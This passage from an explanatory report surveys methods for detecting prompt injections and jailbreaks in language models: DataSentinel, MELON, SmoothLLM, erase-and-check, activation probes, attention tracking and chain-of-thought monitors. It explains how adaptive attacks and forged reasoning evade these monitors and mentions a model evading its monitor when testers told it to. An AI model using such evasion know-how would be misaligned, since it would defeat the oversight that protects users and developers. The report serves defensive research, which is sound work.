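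In tests against nine existing attacks, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of the clean texts for any task. It missed at most 7% of the injections for any combination of tasks, and usually missed none. The clean texts were short benchmark items such as text messages and film reviews. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may also flag harmless instructions. An email asking its reader to reply by Friday contains such an instruction, so the false-positive rate on an office inbox could be much higher than 1%.

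The DataSentinel paper also reports tests against attackers who knew the detector's parameters and the template of its instruction, but not the key. The strongest attacker optimised a text against many random keys so that the detector would repeat whichever key it received. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks on six of the seven tasks. A version trained without the simulated attacker missed 16% to 43%.

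On the seventh task, where the guarded model's real task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. An attacker in this position needs only words that push the answer from "positive" to "negative", and such words give the detector no instruction to obey.

### Running an agent twice

An agent's tool calls are another reaction that can be measured. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. If the agent follows the instruction, its next action depends on the calendar entry and hardly at all on the user's request.

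*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects injected instructions by running the agent's model a second time without the user's request. This masked run receives everything the tools have returned so far, along with a neutral prompt to summarise it and carry out any instructions it contains. If both runs propose the same action, such as emailing a stranger, MELON stops the agent before it acts. If only the masked run proposes it, the injection has failed to divert the agent, and the user's task can continue.

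The comparison has to allow for small differences in wording. MELON writes a short description of each tool call, converts it into a vector, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the content. It also stores the calls from earlier masked runs, because an agent may do part of the user's task before turning to the injected one. Zhu and colleagues removed these features one at a time, with GPT-4o as the guarded model. The attack success rate was 0.95% for the full system and 1.75% without the stored calls. The rate rose to 17.33% when they compared the agent's whole response instead of just its tool calls.

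They tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, using four standard injection attacks:

| Guarded model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

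MELON greatly reduces successful attacks, but the agent also completes much less useful work. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions stored somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks and shouldn't count as errors. They have a point, since anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. But people want agents to work through to-do lists, and MELON can't distinguish a list that the user trusts from one that an attacker has changed. Repeating the user's request after each tool result recovered some of the lost work, with GPT-4o completing 76.3% of the harmless tasks at an attack success rate of 0.3%.

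MELON also can't detect attacks that need no tool call. Of 66 attacks it missed, 48 relied on the agent's written answer, for example to persuade the user to buy something expensive. In another ten, the agent used information it already had but the masked run fetched it again, so the tool calls didn't match.

The paper's subtitle describes the defence as "provable". This refers to an extended version with n different neutral prompts, whose similarity scores the system averages. If attacks have an expected score of μ, and the threshold θ is below μ, the probability of missing one is at most

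exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018, apparently by mistake.) The bound assumes that the runs are independent, but they all use the same model on the same attacker's text and are likely to fail together. It also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, which an attacker would try to prevent.

### Altering the prompt and taking a vote

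A jailbreak program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) could find strings of gibberish that made a model comply with a harmful request when an attacker added them to the end. While looking for a defence, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these strings were fragile. GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but changing 10% of a string's characters could bring the rate below 1%.

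SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The guarded model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbroken. The system then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

Robey and colleagues calculate how well the vote works under a simplifying assumption, that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its added string change. From this they derive α, the probability that one altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The whole defence then succeeds with probability

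Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time and a vote of ten stops it 99.4% of the time. But if α is only 0.3, the vote reduces the chance from 30% to 15%. Voting thus strengthens whatever tendency the single copies have, which hurts the defender if most copies of an attack survive the changes.

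Attacks in ordinary language survive SmoothLLM's changes to the prompt better than gibberish does, because a sentence with a few wrong letters is still readable. In one such attack, PAIR, a language model writes persuasive prompts. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. An adaptive version of GCG did no better against SmoothLLM than the original, but it optimised its strings against a simplified substitute for the defence, so a more direct attack might have done better.

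Changing characters also makes harmless prompts harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

Later work therefore changed the prompt in other ways. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites the prompt while keeping its meaning, instead of changing characters at random. This requires another language model, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that the extra model adds computation and may itself need protection. Its own method adds random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, so it needs no paraphrasing model.

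### Deleting text until the request appears

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a procedure that removes pieces of a prompt and gives each shortened version to a safety filter. In the simplest case, the attacker adds text only at the end. The procedure checks the full prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each deletion. If the filter flags any version, the procedure flags the prompt.

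If the filter flags a harmful request P, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag P followed by any string of up to d tokens. If the attacker adds seven tokens, for example, the version with seven tokens deleted is exactly P. The detection rate on a set of harmful requests under such attacks therefore can't be lower than the filter's detection rate on the plain requests. Kumar and colleagues measured the filter's rate on AdvBench as 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for a small trained classifier based on DistilBERT, the latter on 120 test requests.

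The filter only has to recognise the plain request, not withstand attacks. When the DistilBERT filter was used on its own, GCG strings of 20 tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. But the guarantee only covers requests that the filter recognises. An attacker can reword the request, translate it or spread it over a conversation, and then deleting tokens doesn't leave text that the filter recognises. The guarantee also doesn't cover additions longer than d tokens.

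Protection against additions in other places takes many more checks. For a prompt of n tokens, including the attacker's, the full counts are:

| Where the attacker may add up to d tokens | Number of checks | n = 12, d = 3 | n = 100, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 4 | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + n + (n − 1) + … + (n − d + 1) | 34 | 298 |
| Scattered anywhere | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 299 | 166,751 |

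For the 12-token prompt, there are 12 ways to delete one token, 11 ways to delete two neighbours and 10 ways to delete three. Including the original prompt, that makes 34 checks. If the deleted tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, there are 12 single tokens, 66 pairs and 220 triples, which brings the total to 299. Allowing for 20 scattered tokens in a prompt of 100 would take more than 10²⁰ checks, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

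More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. Deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" turns a harmless question into a harmful one. If each check had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, 34 checks would flag about 3% of harmless prompts and 299 checks about 26%. Real checks are not independent, since the shortened versions resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by training the DistilBERT filter on shortened harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the filter still labelled 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

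They also offer versions that need less computation but lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of GCG attacks. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of attacks and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

### When the test and the real task differ

All of these methods assume that an attack that would work in real use will also change the test result. A text that hijacks a summary should also keep a model from repeating a key correctly. An instruction that diverts an agent should also produce a tool call when the user's request is missing. To evade detection, an attacker needs a text that works on the guarded model but leaves the test result normal.

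Even when the same model does both jobs, an injection that it ignores as the detector can sometimes affect it as the guarded model. Liu and colleagues used StruQ, a model trained to resist injections, in both roles in known-answer detection. Under their optimised attack, the detector repeated the key in 99% of cases and so missed nearly every injection. Yet 5% of those injections made the guarded model do the attacker's task, and its score on the real task fell from 0.65 to 0.45. A second resistant model, SecAlign, gave similar results. A model's reaction depends on the instruction that comes with the text, and the detector and the guarded model were given different instructions.

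An attacker can exploit this difference because a language model adjusts its behaviour to its context, and may follow an instruction in one setting but ignore it in another. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know the key to make the model follow the request to repeat it. MELON's masked run always lacks the user's task, so an injection can be written to take effect only when that task is present. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated both DataSentinel and MELON, also note that an injection can redefine the terms of the user's task without openly replacing it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that the weakness of known-answer detection is structural and that further training cannot easily remove it.

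The defender can respond by varying the test. Zhu and colleagues tried five neutral prompts, including requests to check grammar or translate, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. A system could therefore choose a prompt at random each time, which would defeat an attack text tuned to a single prompt but not one that reacts to the absence of the user's task. Training against simulated attackers, as in DataSentinel, also helps, but only against attacks similar to those the simulation finds. It is more thorough to measure the guarded model during the real task, for example by reading its attention, so that there is no separate test to recognise.

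Erase-and-check is less exposed to this problem. If the attacker's addition is within the method's limit, the filter always checks the plain request as well, whatever the addition contains. The attacker therefore has to find a request that the filter doesn't flag, and every guard model can be attacked this way.

### The price of extra runs

| Method | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | One run of a 7B detector for each text | 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 for the guarded model's task |
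| MELON | A second run of the guarded model at each step | About twice the API cost |
| SmoothLLM | N answers instead of one | Typically up to 20 times the queries |
| Erase-and-check (DistilBERT) | Many runs of a small filter | 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens; 28 seconds for six scattered tokens |

DataSentinel needs the least computation of these for long tasks. A version built on a 1-billion-parameter model took 0.7 seconds per text and missed 1% of attacks. However, an agent that reads dozens of pages needs a check for each one. MELON's second run can happen in parallel with the first, so it increases computation more than waiting time. SmoothLLM can run with fewer copies. With two, it reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%, with one extra query.

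## What can be read from inside the guarded model?

To answer a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and thousands of activations at each layer. Whoever runs the model can read these numbers without a separate test and use them to estimate how unusual a text is, how close the model is to refusing, or which part of a prompt is influencing the answer. A company that rents someone else's model through a text interface usually can't see them.

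### How surprising the text is

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicted a text. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t before seeing it, and the text has T tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ).

If a model gives four tokens of an ordinary sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average of −ln p is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Four tokens of gibberish with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01 have a perplexity of 316.

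A perplexity filter measures how fluent a prompt is, not whether it is harmful. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter caught every string of gibberish that GCG produced but let through every plain request in AdvBench, all of them harmful, so the guarded model had to refuse those itself. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested injections in emails, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that writes readable text.

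A long prompt can also hide a short piece of gibberish. If 40 ordinary tokens like those above precede ten tokens of the gibberish, the perplexity of the whole is only 7.3. A windowed filter computes perplexity for short stretches and takes the highest value, which would still be 316 here. In the 2023 experiments, when the attack program also optimised for low perplexity, its strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

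Newer attack programs aim for fluent text from the start. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, therefore look for a lasting change partway through the prompt. They measure entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The developer's fixed system prompt supplies the normal level. The detector subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt from each Hₜ and divides by the typical spread, which gives a standardised value Zₜ. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

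Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

If the standardised values are −0.4, 0.3, −0.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4, the running total is 0, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at the sixth token. The total was last at zero at the third token, so the detector marks the fourth as the start of the attacker's text.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a running total of token entropy on 1,012 prompts from five attack programs and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity was bound to fail, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.51 on six models. The best windowed filters reached 0.77 to 0.91, and the running total reached 0.82 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from adding up evidence over many tokens. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of plain surprise (−ln p) did even better than one of entropy (AUROC 0.92 against 0.88). The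 method needs a point where the attacker's text begins, which a jailbreak written persuasively from the first word lacks. The experiments covered only text added at the end of a request.

### Gradients and hidden states

A gradient records how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of a particular reply. The GradSafe detector computes the gradient for a compliant reply to the prompt and compares it with the gradients from known harmful requests. This requires a backward computation through the model, which ordinary text generation doesn't need.

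HiddenDetect reads activations (also called hidden states) directly. It uses a precomputed "refusal vector", the direction in the activations associated with replies such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". The detector computes the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at the prompt's last token in a few selected layers. A high similarity means the model's state resembles one that leads to refusal, even if a jailbreak then suppresses the refusal.

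But which layers should the detector read? Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that the most informative ones vary between models and even between prompts. Their detector, MTK, follows a prompt through all of them. It keeps the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and notes the position of the nearest harmless one. If the two nearest are harmful and the third is harmless, the position is 3. (In practice, MTK averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts.)

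A harmless prompt has low positions at every layer. Jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that writes readable attacks, were closest to the harmful prompts in the middle layers, around 16 to 20, and moved closer to the harmless ones after about layer 22. MTK trains an anomaly detector only on the position lists of harmless prompts and flags any list that looks unusual, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

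Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors on GCG attacks, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. They also measured false alarms on prompts from OR-Bench, which sound dangerous but are harmless:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Dangerous-sounding harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
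| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

MTK had an advantage in the last column, because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts sounded dangerous. When the researchers gave the other detectors such prompts too, most of them raised fewer false alarms but also missed more attacks. SmoothLLM does nearly as well as MTK without reading any activations, probably because GCG's gibberish is easy to disrupt. In a broader and more informative test, covering ten kinds of attack on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations.

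### Training a linear probe

HiddenDetect uses a direction that its designers fixed in advance. A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic trains one to watch a conversation for weapons-related content while the guarded model is answering. At each token t the probe computes

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b).

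Here aₜ is the list of activations at that token, from all layers joined end to end, w holds one learned weight per activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability. For example, with two activations, 1.0 and −2.0, weights of 0.5 and −1.0, and b = −0.5, the logit is 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.0 and the probability is 0.88.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. Training therefore averages the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens before converting them to a probability. If one token has a logit of 12 and the other fifteen have −3, the average is −2.1 and the probability only 0.11. The probe flags content only when it looks harmful over several tokens. In operation, a moving average has the same effect and uses less memory, because it mixes each new logit into a single stored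 number.

The labels cause a harder problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Take two exchanges that open with the same innocent question about vaccines. One stays harmless and the other turns into a request for help with a weapon. At the shared opening the probe sees identical activations, so it must give both the same probability p, although one label is "harmful" and the other "harmless". If every token counts equally, the combined penalty at that point is

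−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to rate an ordinary question about vaccines as harmful with even odds.

The team's solution is to make the most suspicious tokens count most. With z̄ₜ for the averaged logit at token t, the loss for one exchange is

loss = Σ vₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy that the 2025 classifiers also used. The shares vₜ add up to 1. The number τ sets how strongly they favour high scores, and the team used τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has averaged logits of −3, −2, 0 and 4 at four points:

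| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit | −3 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of harm | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Share of the loss | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 97.9% |

If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.04, compared with 1.47 if all four points counted equally, so the probe is barely penalised for having rated the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.9 instead of 1.2, because nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken score of 0.98. This suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag. Scoring everything low doesn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to 1 and a harmful exchange with no high score still has a large loss.

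The 2025 classifiers handled the same problem by gradually shifting to the highest score so far. The team also tried this on the probe, but the weighted loss worked better.

### What the probe achieved and what it costs

To test the probe, Cunningham and colleagues attached it to Claude Sonnet 4 and replayed about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. They used only participants whose attempts were not in the training data, and set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When the probe read activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Every version that read fewer layers did worse. Averaging and the weighted loss each helped alone and worked best together. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

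The probe beat the smaller of two separate guard models and almost matched the larger one, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a strong result for a single weighted sum. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, which suggests that it relies more on the topic and less on what the user wants to do. The test was also static, because the red-teamers hadn't been attacking this probe. The team counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, and acknowledges that this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

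The cost estimate uses Google's openly downloadable Gemma 3 models. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that makes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The team's dimensions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 may be too small. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, give the same model 62 layers of 5,376 activations. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, and the guard model would still need some 12,000 times as many. The probe takes so little computation that a developer can run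 it on every token and call a guard model only when the probe's score is high.

### Probes that combine activations

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately. It can't represent a rule such as "suspicious only if these two activations are both high". Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups:

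score = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + …

Here, a is the average of the activations over the whole prompt. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe, and the researchers train each later term with the earlier ones fixed. The detector can therefore stop after the linear part if the answer is clear and compute the products only for doubtful prompts. On some of the four models they tested, accuracy for particular categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe.

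Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, detect harmful prompts with a small neural network of 12.6 million parameters that reads the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the prompt's last token. It takes less than a millisecond. On two public test sets, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, its F1 scores were 82.7 and 83.5, compared with 84.4 and 81.9 for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. Its F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak doesn't measure how well it detects jailbreaks, because they removed the jailbreaks from that collection and kept only the plain requests. They ran no adversarial tests. They also conclude that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable inside the model, but results from a non-linear network can't establish this.

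### Following the model's attention

At each layer, a model has several attention heads, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. When an injection succeeds, the model has to use the attacker's text to produce its response. Attention Tracker looks for this shift. In one version of the method, each head's focus on the user's task is

focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(document)),

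where A is the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to each part. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus of the selected heads. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the user's task and 0.10 to the document, its focus is 0.75. If an injected instruction shifts these to 0.06 and 0.34, its focus falls to 0.15, and the attack score it contributes rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

Only some heads react this way. The method finds them by comparing 30 normal sentences with 30 simple injections, and keeps a head only if its average focus falls by more than four times the combined spread of the two groups. It also requires the location of the user's task in the prompt and the complete table of attention values, which the fastest software for running models doesn't store.

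### Five signals on the same attacks

Most of these detectors come from studies with different models and attacks, so their published scores are hard to compare. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran five signals on the same prompt injections. The two researchers work at Operant AI, a security company. Besides Attention Tracker, they tested:

- PIShield, a linear probe trained to tell prompts that contain an injection from clean ones
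- an "exposure probe" by Dong and colleagues, trained to predict whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection
- a role probe based on the work of Ye and colleagues, which measures how much the untrusted text resembles system instructions inside the model
- J-lens, an Anthropic method that converts activations into words the model may go on to use, here with a small classifier that looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud"

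The guarded models were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each, Gupta and Tembey prepared 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls in the same template, with a trusted task followed by external content. A language model then judged whether each response had visibly done what the attacker wanted. On Qwen 800 attacks succeeded, and on Gemma 569. The researchers compared the successful and the unsuccessful attacks with the same harmless controls, which gave these AUROCs:

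| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at recognising successful attacks, while PIShield and J-lens were better at recognising failed ones. On Gemma, J-lens ranked successful attacks little better than chance. A combined score would hide this difference, since over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, PIShield has an AUROC of 0.793 and Attention Tracker 0.794.

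The difference makes sense because one signal shows whether an attack is present, while Attention Tracker measures how much the untrusted text is feeding into the response, which is closer to the harm. An obvious injection, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, leaves a strong trace but is also easy for the model to reject. A note in a support ticket that asks for slightly different output leaves a weaker trace but may well change the response. A detector of an attack's presence therefore reacts most strongly to clumsy attacks, which the model would often have resisted anyway.

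Two other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite support the distinction. Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that told prompts with injections from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But when they used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues also found success harder to read than exposure to an injection. On a smaller Qwen model, their probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure and 0.825 to 0.891 for success.

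Which signal is more useful depends on the decision. A service that discards suspicious documents before an agent sees them needs to detect whether an injection is present. For a service that decides whether to allow an agent's next action, it matters more whether an injection has influenced the agent, since stopping the agent over every failed injection would let attackers disrupt its work at will.

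The ranking of the five signals is less certain than the general pattern. Gupta and Tembey tested only two models of similar size and one template, and had to adapt most of the methods. The exposure probe was trained on agent tasks that looked quite different, and the J-lens version read part of the response as well as the prompt. They also strengthened some failed attacks by adding a text that presents the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that then succeeded. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that merely reacts to the added wording would score well there. But the pattern also holds on Qwen, where they make up only 7%. An AUROC of 0.949 also doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch if it were allowed to flag only one harmless text in a thousand.

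### What else a probe might learn

A probe learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless texts in its training data. If the attacks are mostly long and the harmless texts mostly short, it can score well by measuring length. If the two come from different collections, it can learn to recognise each collection by its formatting or typical topics. Testing on held-out examples from the same sources won't reveal this, because the shortcut works there too.

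Gupta and Tembey cite two studies from 2026 that found such shortcuts. Fomin showed that activation probes can exploit the identity of the dataset, and that their performance fell substantially on a collection entirely absent from training. Li, Fan and Zhuang examined a probe that detects injections against agents that operate a computer through screenshots, and found that differences in length, position or visual appearance could explain its near-perfect AUROC. Theirs was a case study of a single model, but it shows that a high score doesn't prove that a probe has learned to recognise malicious instructions.

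The remedy is to remove the shortcuts before drawing conclusions, as Ye and colleagues did by training their role probes on identical passages. Gupta and Tembey put attacks and controls in the same template, but the contents still differed in length and style, and they acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect these differences. Khatri and colleagues trained and tested on parts of the same collections, so the objection applies fully to their results.

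Even a probe that has learned the right feature isn't secure, because an attacker with enough access can search for a prompt that jailbreaks the model while keeping the monitored activations in the range the probe classifies as harmless.

### Turning activations into words

A probe returns a number and has to be trained separately for each property. Hauke and colleagues instead translate activations into sentences with a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. The first, the verbaliser, describes a set of activations, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training therefore favours descriptions that include what the activations contain. A judge model then reads the descriptions and decides whether they reveal an injection. The judge isn't given the original prompt, so the attacker can't address it directly.

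In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B summarised 50 hospital discharge letters containing a hidden instruction, disguised as a style guide, to write something short and reassuring without mentioning any diagnoses. The summaries looked normal, and the judge flagged only two of the 50 when it read them. Two physicians who checked a sample of the answers also flagged almost none from this attack. When the judge read the descriptions of the activations instead, it flagged 49 of the 50, along with one of the 50 letters that contained no injection. It also flagged 49 of 50 on Llama 3.3 70B.

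The method did much worse on another attack, which forged the markers that separate one speaker from another to make Gemma covertly recommend a particular drug. The attack worked in all 50 cases, but the judge flagged seven from the descriptions and none from the answers. On Llama, it flagged no more of these attacks than of the clean letters. The judge's instructions also described the general categories of attack in the experiment, so the results apply to known types. A verbaliser may also write what it expects to find instead of what the activations contain, although the results on the clean letters suggest that it does not make everything up. Nobody has yet tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it.

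It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to run the model over the finished conversation a second time and then write a description for each token of the answer. That could be practical for a few medical reports, but much less so for a busy chatbot.

A smaller experiment in the same paper examined when signs of danger appear. Gemma refused 14 of 20 harmful medical requests and complied with six. While it was still reading the requests, the descriptions included a safety concern for 11 of the 14 it refused and for the six it fulfilled, but for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal became reliable only once the model started to answer. As with injections, a sign inside the model that a request is dangerous doesn't show how the model will respond.

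### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can search this text for a plan to follow an injected instruction or get around a rule. A person can also read and check it directly. But the reasoning is itself text that the model generated, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

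According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which the agent had encountered an injection and the exposure probe had detected it. In 30.9% of these steps the model didn't explicitly discuss the risk, so a monitor that read only the model's words would have found nothing. In another 47.0% the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. A monitor could have caught those cases if it treated the mention of a risk as a reason to intervene and not as a sign that the model had dealt with it.

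Attackers can also imitate the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues made 626 attempts to steer a model with forged reasoning, and used a probe to measure how closely each forgery resembled the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded in 9% of the cases with the least resemblance and 90% of those with the most. The model itself can also sometimes evade the monitor, at least when testers tell it to, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

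## How many false alarms can a detector afford?

A service that deploys a detector has to choose a threshold for flagging text, whichever signal the detector uses. If attacks are rare, even a threshold that few harmless texts exceed can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### One million exchanges

Suppose a chatbot handles one million exchanges, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 42% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 42 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so about 0.4% of its 10,041 flags are correct.

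In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

This share is the detector's precision. With 100 attacks in a million exchanges, it changes as follows:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1% | 42 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
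| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 42% | 0.05% | 42 | 500 | 7.7% |
| 42% | 0.0042% | 42 | 42 | 50% |

Catching every attack would barely improve precision. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% would help much more, but 12 of every 13 flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one in 24,000 harmless exchanges.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson also expected staff to stop trusting a system long before most of its alarms were false.

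The 100 attacks in a million are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Tests of detectors use far higher shares. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879. On a test set that was half attacks, about 80% of its flags were right, but this would fall to 7.6% if attacks were 2% of the samples and to 0.4% if they were 0.1%. The figure also depends on the kind of harmless text. At the 2% share, it was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were deliberately difficult.

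How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged exchanges go to a second detector that needs more compute, 10,000 flags send it 1% of the traffic. If a person reviews each flag, the service pays for 10,000 reviews to find 42 attacks. If the system blocks whatever it flags, nearly 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered.

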